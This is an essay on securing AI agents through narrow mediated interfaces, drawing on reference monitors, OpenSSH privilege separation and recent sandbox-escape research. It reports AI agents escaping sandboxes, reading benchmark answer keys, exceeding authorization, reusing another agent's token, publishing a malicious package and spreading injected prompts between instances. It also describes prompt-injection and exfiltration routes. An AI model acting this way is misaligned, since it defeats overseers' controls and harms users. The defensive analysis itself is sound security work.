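# Narrow mediated interfaces between AI agents and privileged systems

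## What a mediated interface is and what it protects

A narrow mediated interface is a channel through which an AI agent passes information or requests to a computer system with more authority than the agent. The channel is narrow because it carries only a few kinds of message, which its designers fix in advance. It is mediated because a separate program, which the agent cannot alter or bypass, checks every message. The idea comes from operating-system security in the 1970s, when engineers had to let untrusted programs use a shared machine without giving them control of it. It matters again because AI agents now read material written by strangers, such as web pages, e-mail and bug reports, and act on it.

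An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools. It might open a file, test the code in it, and use the result to decide what to do next.

### An agent that reads bug reports

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs bugs in a GitHub repository. Strangers write the entries in the project's public issue list, and many of these describe real bugs.

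The simplest design gives one agent both the reports and the right to change the code. The maintainers write a prompt *p* that describes the job, the software appends the text of a report *d*, and the model computes its response from the two joined together, *F(p‖d)*. Nothing stops the writer of *d* from adding instructions. A report can describe a genuine weakness in the login code and then request a new file that opens a back door, and the model may treat both as part of the job. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Developers can train models to resist it or filter the input for suspicious text, but Jacob and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to these defences still get past them. Their definition of prompt injection excludes reports that are merely false. A report that names the wrong file misleads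 the agent without changing its task, and an interface needs other checks for that.

The opposite design is complete isolation. The process that can change the code receives nothing from the reports, so no injected instruction can reach it. But the location of the bug can't reach it either, so the process has to guess at a plausible fault and repair, which is close to useless in a repository with thousands of files.

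A restricted message lies between these. One component reads the reports but cannot change anything. It sends a file name, a line number and a type of bug chosen from a fixed list. Another component, which never sees the report, opens the file at that line and looks for the fault. Jacob and colleagues built and measured a system like this. A hostile reporter can still influence which line the second component inspects, but the message has no field for sentences.

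The privileged system is the component that can change the code. More generally, the term covers any program, service or model that can do what the agent is not allowed to do itself. The mediator is the program that checks the message. Here it would confirm that the file exists, that the line number falls inside it and that the bug type is on the list, and it would refuse or rewrite any message that fails these checks. The trusted computing base is every part that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In this example, it consists of the mediator, its list of permitted values, and the operating system, which stops the agent from writing to the repository directly.

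The agent stays outside that set. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes no assumption about how the model behaves and treats it as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. The security claim then does not depend on which model the developers use, or on why a model went wrong. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the drawback of using a second language model as the mediator. Such a model could judge messages that no simple rule covers, but nobody can prove that it will always enforce its rule. If it correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1 per cent.

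### The reference monitor, and two principles

In the early 1970s the US Air Force had a similar problem with human users instead of agents. It wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them wrote and ran their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. This component checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

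Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can disable it. It must always be invoked. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise there is no basis for certifying that it works.

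A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is considered the reference monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and Anderson noted that several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

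The bug-report mediator can fail in the same ways. If it runs under the agent's own account, the agent can edit it. If the agent still has a password from an earlier job, and that password lets it write to the repository, it can bypass the mediator. And if the mediator is a large general-purpose program, nobody can be sure what it lets through.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew eight design principles from experience with such systems. Complete mediation, one of two that recur throughout the work on agents, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request, and schemes that save time by remembering an earlier approval are suspect because permissions change. The requirement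 is hard to meet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites internal evaluations at OpenAI in which agents bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. It limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. The developer of a conventional program can choose those privileges once, but an agent needs different ones for different tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different privileges, and its working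 memory now contains whatever strangers wrote on the page. Clearing the memory before setting new privileges is safe, but it discards useful work.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why a mediator should list what it permits and refuse the rest. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and someone complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and goes unnoticed in normal use. Their paper defines a close ancestor of the mediated interface, the "protected subsystem". Only the subsystem's own procedures can touch its data, and outside programs can call those procedures only at designated entry points.

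### The confused deputy

A system can do harm even if it checks every request and each one is authorized. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users specify a file for debugging output, and one user specified the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

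Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It had the staff's permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, and a request to open a file did not specify which applied. The compiler could not reject all names in the system directory, since some users had a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for a program to select one of its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user with no rights to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler.

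The process that repairs code is a deputy in this sense, because it holds the maintainers' authority over the whole repository but takes its target from a stranger's report. If the message may name any file, a false report can direct the process to the scripts that build and publish the software, and checking the format of the file name and line number will not prevent this. A mediator can reduce the danger by accepting only files that belong to the current task. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted values should not influence trusted ones.

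### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a remote computer over the internet, is the best-documented early example of a narrow interface in a widely exposed program. Its server has to accept connections from anyone, and it needs superuser rights (unrestricted control of the machine) to sign with the machine's private key, consult the password database and create terminals for users. In the older design, one process did all of this for each connection, so a single programming error could give a remote attacker control of the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two.

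An unprivileged child process handles all network traffic. Until the user has logged in, it runs under an identity that nothing else uses and can see only one empty directory, where it cannot create files. The parent process, called the monitor, keeps the privileges and waits for requests from the child, which can make only a few kinds of request before login.

| Request from the child | Reply | What stays with the monitor |
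|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the key exchange | A suitable set of parameters, once | Access to the file that lists them |
| Signature on the key exchange | A signature, once | The server's private key |
| Check of a user name | Valid or not | The user database |
| Check of a password or a user's key | Accepted or not | The password database and the decision itself |

The monitor also enforces a fixed order. It first accepts only requests for parameters and for a signature, then only a request to check a user name, and only after that an attempt to log in. It shuts down if it receives a request that is not allowed at the current stage. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with that user's ordinary rights, and the remaining privileged requests are mostly for fresh keys and a terminal.

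An attacker who takes complete control of the child before login can make any system call the child could make, but finds no files to read and cannot interfere with other processes, including the children that serve other connections. According to Provos and colleagues, the attacker can still open network connections from the machine and exploit the trust that other computers place in its address, learn minor facts such as the system time, and use up computing resources. The attacker can also send malformed requests to the monitor in search of a bug there, so the interface needs the most careful audit. An attacker who takes over the child after login gains only the rights of the logged-in user.

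In this design, about two thirds of the code, including libraries, runs without privilege: 17,589 lines, compared with 8,391 that run with it. The monitor itself is 900 lines. Provos and colleagues infer that two thirds of future programming errors will not lead to an escalation of privilege, though this assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Past bugs are stronger evidence. An integer overflow in the handling of network packets and a flaw in an outside compression library could both have given remote attackers superuser rights without a login, and in the new design the affected code runs in the unprivileged child process. The separation also limited the damage from a serious flaw in one of the login methods, which was discovered only after the work was finished. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775, a negligible slowdown. OpenSSH has since made the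 separation mandatory.

This was easier for a login server than for an agent because a login server does one thing, so its designers could list every privileged operation in advance. It also helped that the monitor is a conventional program, which treats a password as a string of bytes to compare. When the privileged side is a language model, text in a well-formed field can act as instructions. Jacob and colleagues, who cite OpenSSH as their precedent, therefore have a quarantined agent read the reports and a privileged agent choose the actions, and they let no free text pass to the privileged agent.

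### Integrity and secrecy

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the unauthorized modification of information from its unauthorized release, and noted that a saboteur can change information without seeing it. A designer can narrow an interface to protect integrity, by limiting how the agent can influence the privileged side, or to protect secrecy, by limiting what confidential information can leave through the channel. The limits for secrecy apply to replies as much as to requests.

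Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, shows that protecting integrity does not always protect confidentiality. It required human approval for many commands that might send data to unknown destinations, but it let a simple command for testing network connections run without approval. That was reasonable for integrity, since the command alters nothing important on the machine. But the command took free text as its argument, and running it triggered an address lookup that carried the text to an outside server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could use this route to leak passwords and keys.

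The signing request in OpenSSH protects the secrecy of the private key but could still leave integrity exposed. The key never crosses the boundary, so a compromised child process cannot steal it. But an impostor needs only the key's signatures. If the monitor signed everything it received, without limit, an attacker could use the server's identity without learning the key. The table of permitted requests prevents much of this misuse by allowing only one signature before login.

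Jacob and colleagues restrict only what flows to the privileged agent. They let anything pass to the quarantined agent, arguing that an attack on it does no harm because it chooses no actions. This argument is sound for integrity, but it holds for secrecy only if the quarantined agent cannot send information elsewhere. If it can search the web or answer the person who filed the report, it could leak source code that the privileged agent sent it for context.

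*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes all eleven real attacks it analyses as failures of information flow, but only three of them as failures of complete mediation. Eleven selected cases can't show how often each failure occurs, but they suggest that a design which protects only the privileged side's decisions leaves much of what attackers want unprotected. An open-source project may accept that because its code is already public, but a company that takes bug reports from the public and keeps its code private cannot.

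## Which sandboxing assumptions hold for a learned agent

The designer of an interface first lists the design's assumptions about the agent, many of which usually come from sandboxing. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach, and the operating system or the hardware enforces those limits. Engineers developed sandboxes for code that might be hostile, and many companies now run agents in the same ones. Sandboxes came with six working assumptions that were close enough to the truth for ordinary software that few people wrote them down. Each one fails to hold, at least partly, for an agent, whose behaviour comes from training.

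### A purpose fixed at installation

A phone app does much the same job every day, so the makers of Android could draw up a list of permissions for apps. The developer chooses which permissions the app needs, and the user agrees to them when installing it. Anyone can also analyse the app's code to see whether it needs the permissions it has.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed code to analyse. Permissions set at installation have to cover every task the agent might receive, so they are too broad for any one of them. The ChatGPT app for Mac had this weakness because it could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request required it. A hostile document could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app would then leak the user's later conversations to an attacker.

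A user's approval can also become outdated. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that the operator of a remote tool can change what it does after a user has approved it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking the user again every time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers it inadequate to ask once and then allow many runs. But people stop reading prompts that appear too often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts.

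It is better to set permissions for each task before the agent reads anything from a stranger, and to let the rules depend on what the agent has already done. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that does part of this. Shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic go through four checkpoints that share one history of events. One rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data directory, whether through a shell command or a script. Another can let the agent publish code only after the tests pass. Somebody still has to write these rules, and AWS concedes that they can look hard to read and write.

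### Code kept apart from data

Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so bytes that arrive from outside cannot run as a program. Attackers learned to get around this rule by chaining together fragments of code already in memory, but the rule still stops the simplest attacks. Prepared statements protect databases in a similar way. The programmer sends the query with gaps in it, and the database treats whatever later fills the gaps as plain values.

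A language model has no such protection, because it receives the user's request and a stranger's text as a single stream of tokens (word fragments). Developers have trained models to ignore instructions between special delimiters, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past such training. The training does help, though. Anthropic reports that on one public benchmark of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt each to the defence.

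A complete separation would also prevent some behavior that users want. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarize an entry in an issue list, finds that the entry depends on another one, and summarizes both. The agent changed its task because of text it read, and this helped the user. The example differs from an attack in who wrote the text and how far the text changes the task. Web browsers have a comparable problem with pages that load scripts from elsewhere, but a browser knows the address each script came from and can confine the script to a frame. An agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no firm way to confine its effects.

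Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from other text could be misused. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher e-mailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, a scheme based on trusting the user's words would not have blocked them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations would have stopped the theft. The designer of an interface should therefore treat any text that reaches a model as a possible instruction, whatever its label, and use a conventional program for the firm checks.

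### Hostile or harmless, once and for all

Administrators usually classify software as trusted or untrusted when they install it. To take over a trusted program, an attacker had to exploit a bug, and fixing the bug ended the danger. OpenSSH confines the process that handles network traffic because of this risk. An agent, however, can come under an attacker's influence in the middle of a run just by reading a document. If the document also alters the agent's stored memory, as in the attack on the ChatGPT app, the agent begins its next session under the attacker's influence.

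An agent can also exceed its limits without an attacker. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody had thought to write down.

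OpenAI describes a similar case from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute authorized OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string. While looking for a way in, the model took two unauthorized actions, one of which involved an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use their internet access, and it named this as a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions are easy to give and might have prevented some of these cases, but a limit that exists only in an instruction works only as long as the agent follows it. The mediator therefore has to enforce the same limit from the start of the run, assuming that the agent may already be pursuing a different goal.

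### The cost of finding a flaw

Software with undiscovered flaws can stay safe for years if a specialist needs weeks to find one and there is little to gain. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether agents have changed this. In each of the 18 scenarios in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, a model inside a container has to read a file outside it. A container is a packaged environment that has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system.

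Every scenario contains a publicly documented weakness that the researchers introduced on purpose. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs individual ones, and six the kernel. The container sits inside a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. The researchers give the model a command line and tell it to escape, but don't tell it which weakness is present. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact contents of the file. Security experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need.

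Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour, the large models usually escaped. Most of these scenarios involve careless settings that also occur in real developer tools. On level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 56 per cent. No model solved any scenario on levels 4 or 5. Across all levels, the two leading models escaped in about half of their runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku did so in 18 per cent and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16 per cent.

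Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker or a malfunctioning agent could afford many attempts. Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so a sandbox that survives a short test may fail in a longer one. When the researchers told the models which weakness to look for, both leading models succeeded much sooner at small budgets, and Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the flaw. The models also found four unintended ways out that the researchers had overlooked, even though they specialize in this kind of test. One was through default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine.

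The results were out of date within two months, when Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with budgets of 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. All 14 of its failed runs ended with a crashed sandbox, generally because the agent had used a destructive exploit. The budget was 40 times larger than before, so the gain does not come from the model alone, but an attacker can also use a larger budget.

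In SandboxEscapeBench, models were told to escape from sandboxes with planted, known flaws and without the monitoring that a company might have, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents escape from well-run systems. In a later test, described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits, a researcher challenged OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on his own computer, and it did so three times. It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After he fully updated the system, it used flaws that were public but had not reached the people who package the software, or that nobody had classed as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the agent found several previously unknown flaws. The test covered one machine and one specialized model, but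 the agent worked on its own for hours and abandoned approaches that failed.

A designer should therefore assume that the agent will search everything it can reach for flaws, including every feature it can call. Removing unused features matters more than it did when that search required an expert, and the length of a run and the number of retries become security settings. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat a plain container as insufficient by default, and cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine is the bare minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

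When the operating system denies an ordinary program access to a file, the program receives an error code and either stops or runs whatever branch its author wrote for that case. An agent can respond to the denial by looking for a way around it, using the error as information about the problem.

The software developer Willison (2026) gives a harmless example. He asked Claude Fable 5 to test a tool for running small virtual machines, but the agent's own environment could not run such machines. The agent noted a "Plan B" and moved the tests to a server at GitHub, the code-hosting company. Willison considered this creative, and no rule forbade it. The same persistence did damage in one of the Anthropic evaluations he describes. Claude tried to register on PyPI, a public library of software packages, which required an e-mail address, but the e-mail services it tried required a phone number. After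 several failed attempts to get a number, it found an e-mail provider that did not require one, and it uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems.

Models differ widely in how long they keep trying. In the original runs of SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 gave up before using its whole budget in 92.3 per cent of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

The wording of a refusal can affect what the agent does next. In an AWS demonstration of Strands Box, an agent is allowed to post to a chat channel three times in ten minutes. When it tries a fourth post, the refusal message includes the rule, so the agent can wait instead of searching for another way to post. This helps an agent that needs to know its limits, but an agent under an attacker's influence also learns which rule to get around. Stating the rule is therefore safe only if every other route to the same resource goes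 through the same check. Repeated refusals are also a good reason to pause the run and alert someone.

A mediator's refusal can also stop an agent from repairing harm it has caused. Willison recounts an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the automatic approval system in Claude Code. In a few runs, Claude noticed that it had started a malicious process and tried to stop it, but the approval system blocked the command. The mediator should always leave the agent some safe action, such as ending its own run or calling for a person.

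### Separate instances that do not cooperate

Two copies of an ordinary program in separate sandboxes can cooperate only if someone has programmed them to. Designers knew that hostile programs might signal to each other through shared resources, but this required an attacker at both ends and an agreed way to encode messages. Agents can communicate without an attacker or an agreed encoding, since any agent that can read a shared file can understand and act on a message that another agent has left there.

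This happened in the intrusion at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents communicated between their sandboxes through a shared package service. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that personal agents could do the same through e-mail, chat channels and shared documents. In his view, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on are the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine.

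Such a channel can arise without anyone intending it. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff posted the successful prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, then realized that some internal agents read that system. They added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. In another case, the access token that GPT-5.6 Sol found during the UK tests had come from an agent at a different company.

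The designer should treat all instances as parts of one possible attacker. Each instance needs its own storage, or shared storage that it can read but not write. Limits also have to apply to all instances combined. If one agent may make three requests an hour and the company runs a thousand agents, the privileged system may have to withstand three thousand requests an hour that serve a single plan. Anthropic warns against a related mistake in systems where one agent delegates reading to another. The main agent may trust a summary more than the original page because the summary came from another agent, even though a hostile page could have influenced it.

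### Behaviour in tests as a guide to use

A conventional program that passes a test will normally pass it again unless someone changes the code or its environment. Engineers rely on this when they approve a release after testing. But an agent's behaviour varies between runs of the same task, and it also depends on wording, the length of the run and how the agent interprets its situation.

SandboxEscapeBench shows several ways that test results can mislead. First-reply refusals were a poor measure of GPT-5.2's caution. It refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, but language resembling a refusal appeared later in about 46 per cent of its runs, and models that refused in one turn often went on to complete the task. Results for one version were also a poor guide to the next. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5, and the researchers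 could not establish why. Sandbox crashes did not occur in the original runs, only in those with stronger models and larger budgets.

An agent may also act on false beliefs about its situation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached the systems of real organizations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had real access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise. A random sample of a few thousand of these runs would probably have contained no such case. Anthropic's models have also sometimes recognized that they were being tested, and good conduct in a test may not carry over to real work.

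Good test results for the model are useful because a model that rarely misbehaves leaves the mediator less to block, but they cannot replace an enforced limit. The mediator is a conventional program, so its test results do carry over to deployment, and a designer can test it with requests that no agent has yet made.

### The dispute over containment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes most attacks on agents to a failure to apply established principles. An operating-system kernel already has to handle any request from a hostile process safely, and the paper extends this requirement to every interface an agent can reach. On this view, sandboxing never required a program to have a fixed purpose, always serve the same party, run alongside only isolated programs or have a record of good behavior. Engineers came to rely on these extra assumptions because it saved work, and they are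 the only assumptions that have failed.

This is largely right but incomplete. Sandboxes for hostile code were never meant to protect a receiver that might obey the text it reads, and the paper lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem. The difficulty of finding flaws also matters, because the kernels that confine agents today have millions of lines of code and nobody has verified them completely. It would be irrelevant for a monitor as small and thoroughly verified as Anderson wanted, since there would be no flaws to find.

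The paper argues against relying on better-trained models instead of outside controls, as some developers would prefer, because ordinary language is too ambiguous to serve as an authorization and a model may behave differently when a run is repeated or an attacker changes the input. It accepts that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort, slow the agent and prevent it from completing some tasks. Adding a second model as a guard gives limited protection, because attackers can prepare one part of an input for each model and defeat both.

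The more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it, a view for which the paper cites Green's essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). The paper responds by tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to a service that could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. The builders had left that path unchecked, so the case does not prove that containment must fail. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

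The paper also claims three advantages for explicit policies. People can trace a decision to a stated rule. They can check the rules and the enforcing software against a specification. They can also tighten a policy safely, because removing a permission never allows anything that was previously blocked, as long as the enforcement is correct and does not change.

This reply explains one incident convincingly, but as a general answer it assumes much of what is in dispute. The paper's guarantees hold if the trusted computing base works correctly, and the objection is that a capable agent will find the places where it doesn't. After almost any escape, an analyst can identify a principle that the builders violated, but that does not show that the builders could have found the fault beforehand. In the third Trail of Bits escape, the agent exploited unknown flaws in the software that formed the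 enclosure, without needing a forgotten service or careless setting.

In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) concluded from this result that the method won't work. But a reader commenting on his article quoted another part of the test, which supports the paper. The agent also attacked Firecracker, a virtual machine system with a deliberately small attack surface. It used other kernel flaws to lock up the whole machine but did not escape, though the tester acknowledged that it might have with more time. James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), takes a similar middle position. He says researchers had foreseen such escapes, and his group has proposed new hardware and software to make them harder.

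In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, but that a network proxy it had built itself had failed. Forkast, a trade news site, has since reported a flaw that allowed an escape from the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. If the report is accurate, isolation software can fail even after long use by many companies.

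Tightening a policy is also less safe than the paper's third advantage suggests. Removing a permission from a list doesn't change the enforcement code, but a rule that depends on the agent's earlier actions requires new code to record and interpret them. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges this problem in Strands Box, whose interpreters and network interceptors are all part of the trusted computing base. A bug in any of them could let an agent bypass the policy.

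For a narrow interface, the objection applies more strongly to the sandbox than to the mediator. A mediator that handles only a few kinds of message can be small enough to audit thoroughly, like the 900-line monitor in OpenSSH. The sandbox that keeps the agent from bypassing the mediator is usually far larger. A designer who expects a very capable agent can run it on a separate machine whose only connection is through the mediator, though this is less convenient.

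### The semantic gap

A mediator that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong thing because of the semantic gap between a policy and the information available to enforce it. People state policies as intentions, such as "do not share sensitive data", but an enforcement point receives only a file name, a network address or a request.

Conventional systems enforce different rules at different layers, placing each rule where the software has the information needed to apply it. The operating system decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies to send to which website. An agent turns a sentence directly into low-level actions, with no layers in between where a designer could place such rules.

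CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The enforcement point therefore accepted a request about a stranger's booking as readily as one about the user's own. According to Anthropic, a third party disclosed a similar fault in Claude Cowork. Its network proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload the user's documents to those servers under an attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination but not whose account was being used. Anthropic now allows only requests that carry the session's own token.

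Enforcing rules at a better layer can narrow the gap. An agent that operates a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where it clicks would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the web requests those clicks produce. Posting a comment results in a request that the website's developers can identify, whatever the agent clicks. But a rule at one layer doesn't cover what happens at another. In Strands Box, only the operating system controls access to files that a user grants to the agent directly, and reading them leaves no entry in the shared history. A rule that blocks network access after the agent reads customer data will therefore not take effect if the data is in one of those files.

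Translating intentions into enforceable rules is an unsolved problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that the formal version of a policy must permit and forbid the same actions as the ordinary-language version in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the ordinary-language policy is ambiguous. Someone first has to define its terms, such as which data counts as sensitive and which sites are trusted. The designers then need to restrict both versions enough to compare them reliably, and to limit how far the two can diverge as the task changes. Existing systems generally let a language model do the translation and do not validate the result, so a strict mediator may enforce a mistaken policy.

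A narrow interface avoids part of this problem because its designers decide in advance what each field means. The mediator for bug reports only checks three fields against fixed rules, so it doesn't have to judge whether a message is harmful in general. It still can't tell whether the reported line contains the bug, or whether the reporter chose it to draw attention away from another line.

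## Listing every path from the agent to a privileged reader

The mediator for bug reports protects the code only if its three-field message is the agent's sole route to anything that can change the code. An agent usually has other routes. It saves files, changes settings, leaves notes for its next session and calls services on the same machine, and programs with more authority may act on any of these. Such a program is a privileged reader, whether it opens a file, runs it or answers a call. Designers have to find all of these readers to achieve complete mediation.

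### An inventory for a coding agent

The designer begins by listing everything the agent can write or call, including files, settings, environment variables (named values that change how programs behave), every tool's arguments, local services and network addresses. For each item, the designer records every component outside the sandbox that reads it, runs it or acts on it, even days later. The designer then notes each reader's authority, which is what it could do if the agent chose its input. Some readers write output that other programs read, so the designer adds that output to the list and repeats the process until a pass adds nothing new.

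A path needs treatment if the reader can do something the agent is not allowed to do. The designer can close the path by taking away the agent's access or removing the reader. The designer can also convert the path, which keeps it but stops it from giving the agent extra power, for example by running the reader inside the sandbox or making it handle the item as plain text. Any path that is neither closed nor converted has to go through the mediator. Closing is the most reliable choice because it leaves no check to get wrong, but it often removes a feature that people use.

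The table applies this to an agent that writes software on a developer's own computer. Version-control metadata is the information about a project kept by Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. It includes settings that can specify programs for Git to run. A container service such as Docker starts and manages containers on request. A name lookup turns a web name into a numeric address by asking a server, often one belonging to the name's owner.

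| What the agent can write or call | Reader outside the sandbox | What the reader could do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Build tools and editor extensions that run programs they find there | Anything the user can do | Convert: run these tools in the sandbox and turn off automatic discovery |
| Version-control metadata | The editor's Git extension, which scans projects unprompted | Anything the user can do | Close: keep the real metadata out of the agent's reach and accept its changes as plain patches |
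| Editor settings | Task runners and other automation in the editor | Anything the user can do | Close: make the settings read-only for the agent |
| Local container service | The service itself | Read and change the user's files, run programs | Close, or mediate with a broker that offers a few fixed operations |
| Memory store | The same agent in later sessions | Anything those sessions may do | Mediate: record where each entry came from, and let no stranger's text become a preference |
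| Name lookups | Name servers anywhere on the internet | Receive any text contained in the name | Mediate: answer only for names on a list |

The project folder is the hardest path to close, and no designer can close it completely, because a coding agent's job is to produce code that somebody will eventually run. Running the build and tests inside the sandbox delays the point at which the code gains authority, but the code still gains it when the developer accepts the changes and runs them outside the sandbox. The designer should put a review at that step.

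### Pillar Security's seven cases

Many products follow a simpler rule, which allows the agent to write anything inside the project folder and protects everything outside it. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways past this rule in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three work at Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of path. In almost every case, the agent wrote or called something it was permitted to use, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then did what the agent could not do directly. Cohen and colleagues sort the causes into four classes.

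One class is the deny-list, which permits everything not on it. On Apple computers, Antigravity's sandbox profile allowed all operations by default and prohibited some, and the remaining system features were enough to start a program outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against allowing access by default, and the mistake is more dangerous when an agent can combine features and keep retrying.

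Four of the seven cases involve configuration that acts as code. In one, Cursor included an extension that looked for copies of the Python interpreter and started each one to learn its version. The extension ran outside the sandbox, but the agent could write the file that the extension started. Blocking the usual folder names would not have solved this, because the extension recognized a Python environment by the files in it, whatever the folder was called (Lisichkin, 2026, *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*).

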